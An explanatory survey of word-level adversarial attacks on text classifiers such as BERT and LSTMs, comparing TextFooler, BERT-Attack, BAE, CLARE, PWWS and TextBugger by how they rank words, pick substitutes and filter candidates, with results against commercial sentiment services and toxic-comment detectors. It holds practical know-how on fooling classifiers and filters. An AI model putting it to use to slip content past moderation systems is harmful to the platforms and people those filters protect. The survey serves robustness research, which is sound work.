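*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compares three ways of ranking words, using LSTM classifiers that read text in both directions: gradients, leave-one-out scores, and attention, the weights with which a network combines the representations of its words. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

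Leave-one-out scores agreed more with gradients than with attention, with a Kendall's τ more than 0.2 higher on average. On IMDB, AG's News and film-review sentences, the τ between leave-one-out and attention was between 0.30 and 0.35. The τ between leave-one-out and gradients was therefore probably a little above 0.5, which means the two rankings put about three-quarters of word pairs in the same order.

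Jain and Wallace compared leave-one-out scores with a first-order estimate of them, and the two still ordered about a quarter of the word pairs differently. For the estimate, they took the derivative with respect to the current word's entry in the one-hot vector, which equals gradient × input, and dropped its sign. Their comparison therefore doesn't measure how well the gradient norm agrees with leave-one-out.

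A correlation over the whole list can also exaggerate the disagreement that matters to an attacker, because an attacker who will change three words in a twenty-word sentence doesn't need the order of the other seventeen. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) shows a film-review sentence in which nearly all the methods tested marked "technically" as important, yet the average τ between them was 0.01.

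*Reading Why* (2026) tests only the highest-ranked word, deleting it and checking whether the model's answer changes. Deleting the word that leave-one-out ranked highest changed between 53% and 61% of the answers, depending on the model, which was within 0.3 points of the most that any single deletion could achieve. This result was nearly guaranteed, because leave-one-out ranks words by the effect of the same deletion that the test performs. A test that replaced words with synonyms could give a different result.

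### Finding the words that an attack has changed

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) tests rankings against real attacks, though its purpose is to detect altered texts. It takes texts altered by TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug and checks how high each ranking places the changed words. It compares the gradient norm with three alternatives: attention rollout, which follows attention through all the layers; Grad-SAM, which multiplies attention by its gradients; and random choice. The attacked models were RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT.

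The measure, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for changed words near the top of the list. The gradient norm did best overall. Against TextFooler on AG's News, it scored above 0.7 over the top 20 words. On Yelp reviews with one to six changed words, its top 20 contained more than 80% of the changed words. Attention rollout found fewer than 40% in the most heavily altered reviews, though its performance was closer to the gradient norm's on DeepWordBug's misspellings.

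Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path, which should help with saturation, but it brought no visible gain here. It scored about 0.64 against TextFooler on AG's News, whether it averaged 10 gradients or 100.

These results are good evidence for using gradients to find altered words, but weaker evidence for using them to attack. The test ranks words after the attack has replaced them, while an attacker has to rank the original words. It includes only successful attacks, so it can't show which ranking would have made a failed attack succeed. It also computes the loss for the predicted class, which is the wrong label in these altered texts.

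Gradients may work better on the altered texts than on the originals. The attacks usually stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the text close to the boundary between two classes, where saturation is less likely. The scoring rule may also help, since it favours words that the model splits into several pieces, as often happens with rare synonyms and misspellings.

GPS doesn't include leave-one-out among its rankings, but all three attacks in its test use leave-one-out to choose which words to change, either deleting each word or covering it with a placeholder. The gradient norm's success therefore suggests that it often picks the same words as leave-one-out, at least after the attack has replaced them. This test can't establish which ranking would flip more labels, because none of its texts come from an attack that ranked words by gradient.

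## How is the replacement word chosen?

After picking a word to change, an attack generates a list of candidate replacements, removes those that break a constraint, and selects one of the rest, usually by querying the victim model. HotFlip instead uses its gradient estimate to choose the position and the new word together.

### Synonyms and units of meaning

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, which groups English words by meaning. WordNet has no synonyms for many proper nouns, but Ren and colleagues also let the attack replace the names of people, places and organisations. The candidate is the most frequent name of the same type among those that never appear in texts of the correct class. Replacing one city with another keeps the sentence grammatical and probably doesn't change the topic of a news item, but it may make the item false.

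Roth and colleagues note that synonym lists often don't account for the sense in which a text uses a word. In one film review, random WordNet swaps turned "a small love story" into "a belittled honey taradiddle". "Honey" is a synonym of "love" only as a term of endearment, and "taradiddle" is a synonym of "story" only when "story" means a lie.

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) instead uses HowNet, a database that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, or basic units of meaning. HowNet labels each sense of a word separately. One word can replace another if they are the same part of speech and any sense of one has the same sememes as any sense of the other.

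On IMDB reviews, HowNet gives an average of 13.9 substitutes per word, compared with 3.6 from WordNet and 3.4 from embeddings filtered by a language model. Zang and colleagues also ran PWWS's search with each source against BERT on film-review sentences. The attack succeeded on 74.8% of sentences with HowNet, 64.6% with WordNet and 56.2% with embeddings.

Sememe-based substitution relies on the argument that words with the same sememes should have the same meaning, but HowNet's lists of substitutes are looser than that, and include "ham" for "pie". A positive restaurant review stays positive if "ham" replaces "pie", but in SNLI the swap could change the correct label, because "a man is eating ham" doesn't follow from "a man is eating pie".

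### Counter-fitted embeddings

An attacker can also choose from the words whose embeddings are closest to the original word's. Most embeddings are trained on large collections of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The closest words can therefore include antonyms. For example, people write "an expensive restaurant" and "an inexpensive restaurant" in nearly the same contexts, so the two adjectives end up close together.

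*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) shows this with GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, and then corrects it.

| Word | Nearest GloVe neighbours | Nearest neighbours after counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |

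Counter-fitting starts from finished embeddings and moves them to reduce the sum of three costs. Let $d$ be the distance between two words' original vectors, defined as one minus their cosine similarity, and $d'$ their distance after the move. The costs are

$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\, 1 - d') \;+\; \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d' \;+\; \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \max(0,\, d' - d)$$

The first loss term pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles. The second pulls synonyms together. The third penalises any increase in distance between words that started out close, which preserves most of what the embeddings already captured. If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a similarity of 0.8, their distance is 0.2 and they add 0.8 to the first term. If "expensive" and "costly" have a similarity of 0.7, they add 0.3 to the second.

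Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from existing databases. The procedure ran in under two minutes on a laptop. They tested the resulting embeddings on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning. The rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a stronger set of embeddings. The average for individual annotators was 0.78.

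TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, so its similarity threshold removes most antonyms. But even after counter-fitting, the stronger embeddings still ranked the pairs "groom"/"bride" and "dinner"/"breakfast" as much more similar than people judged them to be.

Counter-fitting also leaves each word with a single vector for all its senses. In an example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" can mean something close to "testify" when it means showing that a claim is true, but here it means "display".

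### One word from four sources

Zang and colleagues compare three sources of replacements for the word "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped". The last row of the table adds words that a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it, might produce.

| Source | Candidates for "pie" |
|---|---|
| WordNet | none |
| HowNet | 63 words, including cheese, popcorn, ham, cake, pizza and chocolate |
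| Embeddings, filtered by a language model | tart, pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake |
| Masked language model (illustrative) | glass, serving, soap, butter |

"Shoemaker" is probably on the list because "cobbler" means both a fruit dessert and a person who mends shoes. The masked model's words all fit before "dish", but none means "pie".

A replacement that fits the context can be much more harmful when the original word carries sentiment. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, point out that if "love" is masked in "I love this movie", a masked language model may predict "hate" or "dislike", which fit the sentence but reverse its meaning.

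To fix this, they give BERT the original sentence followed by the masked one, so that the hidden word is part of the input when BERT fills the gap. The attack then removes any candidate whose counter-fitted embedding is too far from the original word's. It lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on MR to 10.7%, compared with 11.5% for TextFooler, and introduced fewer grammatical errors. But Maheshwary and colleagues say that some candidates still aren't synonyms, and that running BERT again for each word slows the attack down.

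### BERT-Attack: leaving the word in place

BERT-Attack masks words only to rank them. To find replacements, it gives BERT the unmasked text and takes the $K$ most likely words at each position. Li and colleagues, who developed the attack, explain this with the sentence "I like the cat". If "cat" is masked, "dog" is just as good a guess, but if "cat" stays visible, BERT's suggestions tend to be closer to it in meaning. This method also needs only one pass through BERT for the whole text, instead of one for each word the attack tries to replace.

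When BERT splits a word into pieces, it makes a separate list of $K$ suggestions for each piece. For a word with $t$ pieces, the attack forms all $K^t$ combinations and ranks them by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sequence is under a language model. It keeps the $K$ combinations with the lowest perplexity and joins their pieces into words. With $K = 50$, a word with two pieces has 2,500 combinations and a word with three has 125,000. Scoring the combinations doesn't count as querying the classifier, since the attacker runs BERT on their own computer.

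Skipping such words made the attack weaker. On Yelp, the victim's accuracy under attack was 5.1% with the extra step and 7.1% without it.

The attack removes stop words from the candidates and, for sentiment tasks only, uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. The table compares its results with TextFooler's when both attack BERT classifiers on 1,000 test texts per dataset. In the SNLI rows, the attacks changed only the second sentence of each pair.

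| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per text | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 0.86 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 0.86 |
| AG's News | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 | 0.63 |
| AG's News | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 0.57 |
| SNLI | BERT-Attack | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 | 0.40 |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 | 0.45 |

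BERT-Attack did slightly better on the longer texts and used far fewer queries, but TextFooler did better on SNLI. The BERT-Attack paper suggests that very short texts give BERT too little context. It also notes that some candidates are antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it. A dictionary can remove only the antonyms it lists, and the attack doesn't filter antonyms on tasks other than sentiment.

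### BAE: replacing and inserting

BAE hides the word and takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions as candidates. Garg and Ramakrishnan use BERT to find replacements that fit the sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", an embedding-based attack might replace "poor" with "broke", while a model that uses the context could produce "terrible". But they warn that BERT may also predict "bad" for "good" in "the food was good", so BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 and, like BERT-Attack, removes antonyms for sentiment tasks.

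BAE can also insert a mask to the left or right of an important word and use BERT to fill it with a new word. The table compares BAE's four versions with TextFooler on 1,067 sentences from MR, showing each model's accuracy after the attack.

| Attack | LSTM | Convolutional network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.2% | 76.7% | 85.3% |
| TextFooler | 25.5% | 21.2% | 30.7% |
| BAE, replace only | 24.2% | 20.8% | 44.1% |
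| BAE, insert only | 19.1% | 19.5% | 32.1% |
| BAE, replace or insert | 15.1% | 15.6% | 20.3% |
| BAE, replace and then insert | 7.5% | 7.9% | 19.2% |

When BAE could only replace words, it did little better than TextFooler against the two older networks and clearly worse against BERT. Most of its advantage therefore comes from inserting words, not from BERT's choice of substitutes. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that replacement works poorly against BERT because the attacking and attacked models started with the same parameters, so words that one model rates as likely don't affect the other much.

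TextFooler left BERT with 30.7% accuracy here, compared with 11.5% in its own paper, so the two papers' results aren't interchangeable. BAE's results on Amazon, Yelp and IMDB are weaker evidence, because each test set had only 100 texts. The "IMDB" texts averaged 18 words, so they were single sentences rather than full reviews.

Insertion keeps all the original words, and the insert-only version had the highest average sentence similarity in most tests. But an added word can change the meaning as much as a replacement can. In one example, "This film offers many delights" became "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights", which is no longer clearly about a film.

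### CLARE: replacing, inserting and merging

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduce CLARE, an attack that can replace a word, insert a word after any position, or make a third kind of edit, merging two neighbouring words into one. To merge, CLARE covers both words with a single mask and fills the gap with one word. For example, filling the gap in "New York" with "York" deletes "New". CLARE merges words only within noun phrases, which makes the results more grammatical.

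The paper lists the candidates for a news item about the US government's "cybersecurity chief".

| Edit | What CLARE masks | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | "cybersecurity" | security, surveillance, cryptography, intelligence, encryption |
| Insert | the gap between "cybersecurity" and "chief" | technology, defense, intelligence, program, project |
| Merge | "cybersecurity chief" | chief, consultant, administrator, scientist, secretary |

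TextFooler can't change this word at all, because its embeddings don't include "cybersecurity".

CLARE considers only candidates that have a high enough probability under a small version of RoBERTa and keep the altered text similar enough to the original. For each possible edit, it picks the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct class. It then keeps the most damaging of the three edits at each position and applies these edits, most damaging first, until the label changes. The ranking therefore takes the new words into account, as PWWS's does.

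Like PWWS, CLARE has to test its candidates before it makes any change. If each of the three possible edits per word had ten candidates, a 46-word news item would need up to 46 × 3 × 10 = 1,380 queries for these tests. The paper's main comparison leaves out query counts, so it doesn't show whether CLARE's higher success rate justifies the number of queries.

That comparison used BERT classifiers and 1,000 texts per dataset, each at most 100 words long. The table shows the results on AG's News, including a version of TextFooler that uses the language model GPT-2 to reject words that don't fit the context. The original texts had a GPT-2 perplexity of 63, which means that predicting each next token was, on average, about as uncertain as choosing among 63 equally likely tokens.

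| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331 | 0.69 |
| TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 145 | 0.74 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 91 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86 | 0.76 |

CLARE's lead was smaller on Yelp, where it succeeded on 79.7% of reviews and TextFooler on 77.0%. The baselines also did worse in this comparison than in their own papers. BERT-Attack's published results on AG's News amount to a success rate of about 89%, and TextFooler's to about 87%.

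When Li and colleagues limited CLARE to one kind of edit on AG's News, it succeeded on 68.1% of texts by inserting, 66.7% by replacing and 47.2% by merging. As with BAE, much of the gain comes from combining edits.

CLARE's edits don't always preserve the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, it changed "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened", which is fluent but no longer rules out that something happened.

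### Filtering the candidates

The filter that takes the least computation checks the part of speech. It stops an attack from replacing an adjective with a noun, but it still allows "good" to be replaced with "bad". Requiring a minimum word similarity can prevent that if the embeddings are counter-fitted, but with plain GloVe embeddings the same threshold would let many antonyms through.

Sentence encoders compare whole texts, so they can catch a synonym that has the wrong sense in its context. In Jin and colleagues' test on MR, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy to 11.5% with a sentence-encoder filter and 6.2% without it, but removing the filter also reduced the average similarity to the original sentences from 0.65 to 0.58. The difference in accuracy was smaller on IMDB, at 13.6% with the filter and 11.2% without it, probably because long reviews offer many more words to attack and losing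 some candidates matters less.

An encoder can still miss a reversal of meaning, because one changed word leaves most of the text intact. Rafiei Asl, Rafiei and colleagues (2024), in *A Semantic, Syntactic, And Context-Aware Natural Language Adversarial Example Generator*, tried to make the filters more precise. Besides fixed thresholds, their attack uses separate thresholds for each word, calculated from its candidates' scores. One score is the sentence encoder's similarity. The other is the probability GPT-2 gives the new word in that position, minus the probability it gives the original.

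Yet one of the paper's own examples of a successful attack changes "Great location!" to "Terrible location!" in a positive review. The rest of the review still praises the staff and the nearby shops, so the review may still be positive overall, but the new sentence means the opposite of the old one. GPT-2 can't prevent this either, since "terrible location" is good English.

A language model rejects words that sound odd, but applying it to a poor list of candidates sharply lowers an attack's success rate. Adding the GPT-2 filter to TextFooler more than halved its success rate on AG's News, while the attacks that got their candidates from a masked model produced more fluent texts and succeeded more often. TextFooler's lists probably contain few words that fit the context, so few candidates pass the filter.

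Of CLARE's two filters, the language-model threshold restricts the attack more. Removing the similarity threshold raised the success rate on AG's News from 79.1% to 82.4%. Removing the language-model threshold raised it to 95.7%, but nearly doubled perplexity to 163 and lowered similarity from 0.76 to 0.61, a larger drop than removing the similarity threshold caused.

Loosening the filters can raise the success rate by letting through texts whose correct label has changed. When Zang and colleagues relaxed the limits on an embedding-based attack against BERT, its success rate on film-review sentences rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. Human readers judged that 56.5% of the successful texts kept their original label, down from 74.5%.

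Many attacks also limit the number of edits. Zang and colleagues reject any text with more than 25% of its words changed. That allows two changes in an eight-word SNLI sentence but 53 in a 215-word review. CLARE instead stops after a fixed number of edits.

### Selecting one of the survivors

If no candidate flips the label, most of these attacks keep the one that most lowers the probability of the correct class. If several candidates flip it, the attacks differ in which one they choose. In the earlier example, TextFooler had changed the sentence to "the acting is splendid and funny" and was looking for a replacement for "funny". Suppose three candidates pass the filters and have these invented scores.

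| Candidate | P(positive) | Similarity to the original sentence |
|---|---|---|
| amusing | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| comical | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| laughable | 0.20 | 0.85 |

PWWS and CLARE choose the candidate that causes the largest drop in probability, so they would choose "laughable". TextFooler and BAE choose the most similar candidate that flips the label, so they would choose "comical". BERT-Attack tests the candidates in order and stops at the first that flips the label, so its choice depends on which of the two words comes first in BERT's list.

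Choosing the word that lowers the probability the most is risky when the filters are weak, because a word that really changes the sentiment will often cause the largest drop. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, PWWS changed "this movie was funny as hell" to "this movie was laughable as hell". The classifier went from 97% confident that the review was positive to 75% confident that it was negative. Many readers would also take "laughable" as an insult, although the rest of the review recommends the film.

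Choosing the most similar candidate reduces this risk without extra queries, because TextFooler has to test all the surviving candidates under either rule. Stopping at the first flip saves queries, but the attack then can't compare the candidates. Choosing the candidate with the largest drop may still help an attacker who plans to use the text against a different classifier, because a text that the victim misclassifies with high confidence may be more likely to fool a second model than one that barely crosses the boundary.

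## Which ranking works best, and does the order matter?

PWWS, which tests every word's substitutes before it ranks the words, flips more labels than the other rankings and changes fewer words, but it also needs the most queries. Ranking by gradient needs the fewest, but its success rate varies more. If the attack can keep replacing words until it reaches the end of the text, a random order is often almost as successful as a ranked one. The order matters far more when the attack can change only a limited amount of the text.

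### The same attack with five word orders

In the most careful comparison, from 2020, Yoo and colleagues varied only the order in which the attack visited the words, keeping the victim model, texts, candidate sets and constraints fixed. They tested four rankings (deletion, replacement with the unknown token, PWWS's score and the gradient norm) and a random order as a control. With every order, including the random one, the attack tried all allowed substitutes for each word it visited and kept the one that most lowered the probability of the correct label.

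They attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR, using 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR. The substitutes came from one of three sources:

- Counter-fitted embeddings, with a word similarity of at least 0.9.
- HowNet.
- WordNet.

With the first two sources, the altered text also needed a BERTScore of at least 0.9. BERTScore matches the words of two texts by their BERT vectors, then averages the similarities. With WordNet, the text needed a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of at least 0.9. The attack skipped stop words, changed each word at most once, and kept its part of speech.

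There are 15 comparisons, from five combinations of model and dataset with three sources each. The table shows four of them, all against BERT. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Order of words | Yelp, embeddings | Yelp, HowNet | MR, HowNet | SNLI, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 33.7%, 189 | 91.9%, 364 | 53.6%, 59 | 84.8%, 47 |
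| Unknown token | 33.2%, 187 | 92.3%, 344 | 53.6%, 58 | 85.1%, 47 |
| PWWS | 35.3%, 259 | 95.1%, 1,300 | 73.6%, 205 | 86.9%, 116 |
| Gradient | 33.2%, 55 | 77.6%, 189 | 56.6%, 46 | 68.4%, 25 |
| Random | 29.9%, 61 | 72.3%, 279 | 48.8%, 49 | 82.6%, 30 |

PWWS had the highest success rate of the five orders in all 15 comparisons. Its median lead over deletion was 2.4 percentage points, though on MR with HowNet the lead was 20 points. Yoo and colleagues still doubt that PWWS is worth using, because in eight of the 15 comparisons it took more queries than full greedy search, whose success rate was about 1.5 points higher on average.

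Deleting each word and replacing it with the unknown token can rank the words of a text differently, but here the choice hardly changed how many labels the attack flipped. The results never differed by more than 1.6 points.

It is less clear how the gradient compares. Yoo and colleagues write that deletion and the unknown token did at least as well as the gradient in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and call them excellent substitutes for it in black-box attacks. Their figures support that count for the unknown token, but deletion matched or beat the gradient in only nine. Many of the margins are below one point. With 1,000 texts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so most of these small differences are weak evidence. The clear differences are with HowNet, where the gradient lost to deletion by 14.3 points on Yelp and 16.4 on SNLI when the victim was BERT, and beat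 it by 3 points on MR.

On SNLI with HowNet, the gradient ranking did 14.2 points worse than a random order. A text's gradient doesn't depend on where the substitutes come from, so the attack should have used the same ranking with all three sources. Yet that ranking did slightly better than random with embeddings (18.8% against 18.3%) and with WordNet (46.9% against 46.2%). Yoo and colleagues don't explain the poor result with HowNet, but it must come from how the ranking combined with HowNet's candidates, or from the software.

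Ranking words by deletion beat random order in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but the median gap was only 1.7 points. The gap was at most 3.8 points with embeddings or WordNet. It ranged from 2.2 points on SNLI to 19.6 on Yelp with HowNet.

### Fewer changed words

The order had a more consistent effect on how many words the attack changed. To keep the comparison fair, Yoo and colleagues compared only texts that every search method had attacked successfully. The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp with embeddings. The third column converts the percentages into words for a review of average length. The last column shows how much the altered texts' perplexity rose under GPT-2, so a larger number means less natural text.

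| Order of words | Words changed | In a 152-word review | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 4.36% | 7 | 27% |
| Gradient | 6.16% | 9 | 38% |
| Unknown token | 6.48% | 10 | 44% |
| Deletion | 6.85% | 10 | 47% |
| Random | 8.18% | 12 | 59% |

In all nine comparisons on BERT, PWWS changed the fewest words of the five orders and the random order changed the most. The true differences may be larger, because texts that every method can alter are presumably the easy ones.

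In all 15 comparisons, however, ranking by deletion used more queries per successful attack than the random order did. This is partly because each average covers only the texts on which that order succeeded. On Yelp with HowNet, deletion succeeded on many reviews where the random order failed, and those harder reviews raise its average.

Yoo and colleagues also compared the orders at equal query budgets, which avoids this problem. With a very small budget, the gradient and random orders did better, because the other attacks were still using their queries to score words. At every larger budget, the deletion and unknown-token orders beat the random order. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the order matters.

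### Gradients and deletion in complete attacks

TextBugger (Li et al., 2018) has a white-box version that ranks words by derivatives and a black-box version that ranks them by deletion. Both choose among the same five edits for each word. Four change its characters by inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, or replacing a letter with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard. The fifth replaces the word with one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe. The attack tests all five edits and keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the original label.

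Li and colleagues used the white-box version against three classifiers they had trained. One was logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted evidence from the words. The toxic comments in the table came from Wikipedia discussions.

| Victim | IMDB | MR | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| Convolutional network | 90.5% | 85.1% | 82.5% |
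| LSTM | 86.7% | 80.2% | 94.8% |

These attacks changed between 4.2% and 10.8% of the words. A control that changed a random 10% of the words never succeeded on more than 2.7% of texts. Li and colleagues take this as proof that an attacker must choose important words. But they don't specify how they edited the randomly chosen words, so some of the gap may come from worse edits in the control.

The black-box version of TextBugger first sends each sentence to the classifier on its own, discards those whose label differs from the whole text's, and sorts the rest by confidence. It then ranks the words one sentence at a time. Suppose a 215-word review has 12 sentences of about 18 words. A full deletion ranking takes 215 queries, but TextBugger can begin editing after about 30, using 12 for the sentences and 18 for the words of the top-ranked sentence.

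This version was tested against ten sentiment services and models, including products from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and succeeded on 65.7% to 100% of IMDB reviews and 65.5% to 98.8% of MR texts. Against five detectors of toxic comments, it succeeded on 58.2% to 82.1%. It was also faster than DeepWordBug. On Google's sentiment service, TextBugger took 33 seconds per IMDB review and succeeded on 70.1%, while DeepWordBug took 267 seconds and succeeded on 43.6%.

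Neither set of results shows whether gradients or queries rank words better. TextBugger's two versions attacked different classifiers, and only the black-box version filters sentences. The comparison with DeepWordBug doesn't isolate the effect of ranking either, because only TextBugger tests alternative edits. The companies behind these services may also have changed them since 2018, and several told Li and colleagues that they would fix the weaknesses.

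Yoo and Qi compared speed more directly in 2021. They ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews, once with its usual deletion ranking and once with a gradient ranking. They also timed their own attack, A2T, which ranks by gradient and uses a smaller model to compare sentences.

| Attack | Total time | Time per review |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, ranking by deletion | 17,268 seconds | 17.3 seconds |
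| TextFooler, ranking by gradient | 8,760 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| A2T | 5,988 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The gradient ranking saved more time than we would expect from the query counts. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on IMDB with TextFooler, only about a fifth of the queries were used to delete each word in turn. Removing those queries shouldn't halve the running time, so the gradient version probably also tested fewer substitutes, or the software handled the two kinds of query differently. Yoo and Qi don't report the gradient version's success rate, so we can't tell from this test whether its attacks failed more often.

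### Why one test found that random order fails

In 2019, Jin and colleagues had judged random order to be much less effective than the benchmark's figures suggest. They replaced TextFooler's ranking with random word selection and attacked BERT on three datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | After ranked attack | After random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
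| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

When the words were not ranked, the attack's success rate fell from about 87% to 21% on MR, from 87% to 14% on AG's News, and from 96% to 34% on SNLI. Jin and colleagues concluded that the attack is ineffective without the ranking.

They limited their random attack to the same share of changed words as the ranked attack, about three words per sentence on MR. The benchmark's random attack didn't have this handicap and could continue until it had tried every word.

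Suppose a twenty-word sentence contains exactly one word whose replacement flips the label. An attack limited to three randomly chosen words has a 15% chance (3/20) of including that word. An attack that tries words in random order without a limit always reaches it, after 10.5 words on average, unless earlier replacements have already made the text too different from the original to meet the similarity constraints. It may also change several other words before it gets to that one.

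The limit may even have been tighter for the random attack than for the ranked one. Jin and colleagues used an average share of changed words, and their description suggests that they applied it to every text in the random attack. If so, the random attack couldn't change more words in a difficult sentence and fewer in an easy one, as the ranked attack could.

The two results are compatible because Jin and colleagues measured how often an attack succeeds with a fixed number of changes, while Yoo and colleagues measured how often it succeeds when it can change as many words as the constraints allow.

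### How few substitutes strict constraints leave

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) also let the attack go through the whole text in random order, and tested this under three sets of constraints. The strict set, which was the benchmark's own, required a word similarity and a BERTScore of at least 0.9. The relaxed set lowered both thresholds to 0.7. The third let the attack replace a word with any of its 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings. The table shows the results for BERT on MR, with deletion first and random order second in each cell.

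| Constraints | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 17.0%, 16.8% | 11.7%, 12.9% | 30.2, 12.5 |
| Relaxed | 78.8%, 76.7% | 20.1%, 22.9% | 67.5, 55.0 |
| None | 99.8%, 99.6% | 16.4%, 20.2% | 147.5, 172.8 |

The success rates differed by about two points at most, and by no more than 1.1 points on SNLI under all three sets. On MR, the random order changed more words each time.

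Berger and colleagues explain the strict results by counting neighbours. The 65,713 words in the counter-fitted embeddings have on average only 0.72 neighbours each at a similarity of 0.9 or more. Words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average, so about 27% of the words have any substitute. These counts are upper limits, because the part-of-speech rule and BERTScore remove more candidates.

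At that rate, a twenty-word sentence would contain about five replaceable words and 14 possible single-word changes. An attack can try nearly all of them, so it hardly matters which word it starts with. But the figure of 0.72 neighbours per word counts every word in the vocabulary once, and the common words that make up most sentences may have more or fewer neighbours.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can't distinguish good search methods from bad ones because its constraints are too strict and its victim models are too easy to fool. Even an attack that picked both the words and their substitutes at random succeeded on 11.5% of the MR sentences, about two-thirds of the ranked attack's rate, with only 5.4 queries.

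The shortage of substitutes can't fully explain the small gap between the orders, because the gap remained small after Berger and colleagues relaxed the constraints. With plenty of candidates, the attack can make up for a poor start by changing more words. Without any constraints, it almost always succeeds.

The same experiments suggest that choosing the right substitute matters more than choosing the right word to replace. Under the relaxed constraints, replacing the deletion ranking with a random order lowered the success rate from 78.8% to 76.7%. Picking each substitute at random as well lowered it to 33.6%. An attacker with few queries should therefore probably prioritize testing substitutes over ranking words.

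### When the order affects success

Neither a shortage of substitutes nor a lack of limits applies to the benchmark's HowNet results, where the random order did much worse on Yelp. HowNet offers many candidates per word, but the altered text still needed a BERTScore of 0.9 compared with the original. This works rather like a limit on the number of changes. As a simplification, suppose that the score is the average similarity of the paired words, that an unchanged word counts as 1, and that each replacement counts as 0.6. A twenty-word sentence can then take five replacements before the score drops below 0.9:

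$$\frac{15 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.6}{20} = 0.9$$

A good ranking uses those five replacements where they hurt the classifier most, rather than on whichever words a random order puts first. This would also explain why PWWS reached 73.6% on MR with HowNet, compared with 53.6% for deletion and 48.8% for random order. PWWS has already tested the substitutes, so it achieves more with a limited number of replacements.

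The benchmark's WordNet results fit this account less well. The sentence encoder limited the total change there too, yet deletion beat the random order by less than one point on every dataset, possibly because WordNet has far fewer substitutes per word than HowNet, so a poor order had fewer chances to waste the permitted change. But nobody tested this by varying the limit and the number of candidates separately.

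### When a ranking repays its queries

The results of Berger and colleagues also show when a deletion ranking saves queries overall. Scoring a text of $W$ words takes $W$ queries. If each word has $T$ candidates, the attack saves $T$ queries for every word it no longer has to visit. Let $s$ be the number of visits that the ranking saves. The ranking repays its cost if

$$s \times T > W$$

Leave-one-out ranking uses 20 queries on a 20-word sentence. If each visit to a word tests ten candidates, the ranking has to save more than two visits to reduce the total number of queries. With one candidate per word, it would have to save more than 20 visits, which is impossible. With 50 candidates, saving one visit is more than enough.

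The measurements on MR follow this pattern. Under the strict constraints, where most words have no candidates, ranking by deletion more than doubled the number of queries, from 12.5 to 30.2. Under the relaxed constraints, it increased the number by about a quarter. Without constraints, it reduced the number from 172.8 to 147.5. The ranking itself took about 20 queries and the total still fell by about 25, so it must have saved about 45 queries on substitutes, roughly the number needed to test one word's candidates.

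A gradient ranking doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need more queries to rank a longer text. In the 2020 benchmark, it used no more queries than the random order in 14 of the 15 comparisons. It is therefore the obvious choice for a white-box attacker who needs many altered texts quickly and can accept a somewhat lower success rate, such as a developer producing training examples.

### Newer tests with and without a limit on changes

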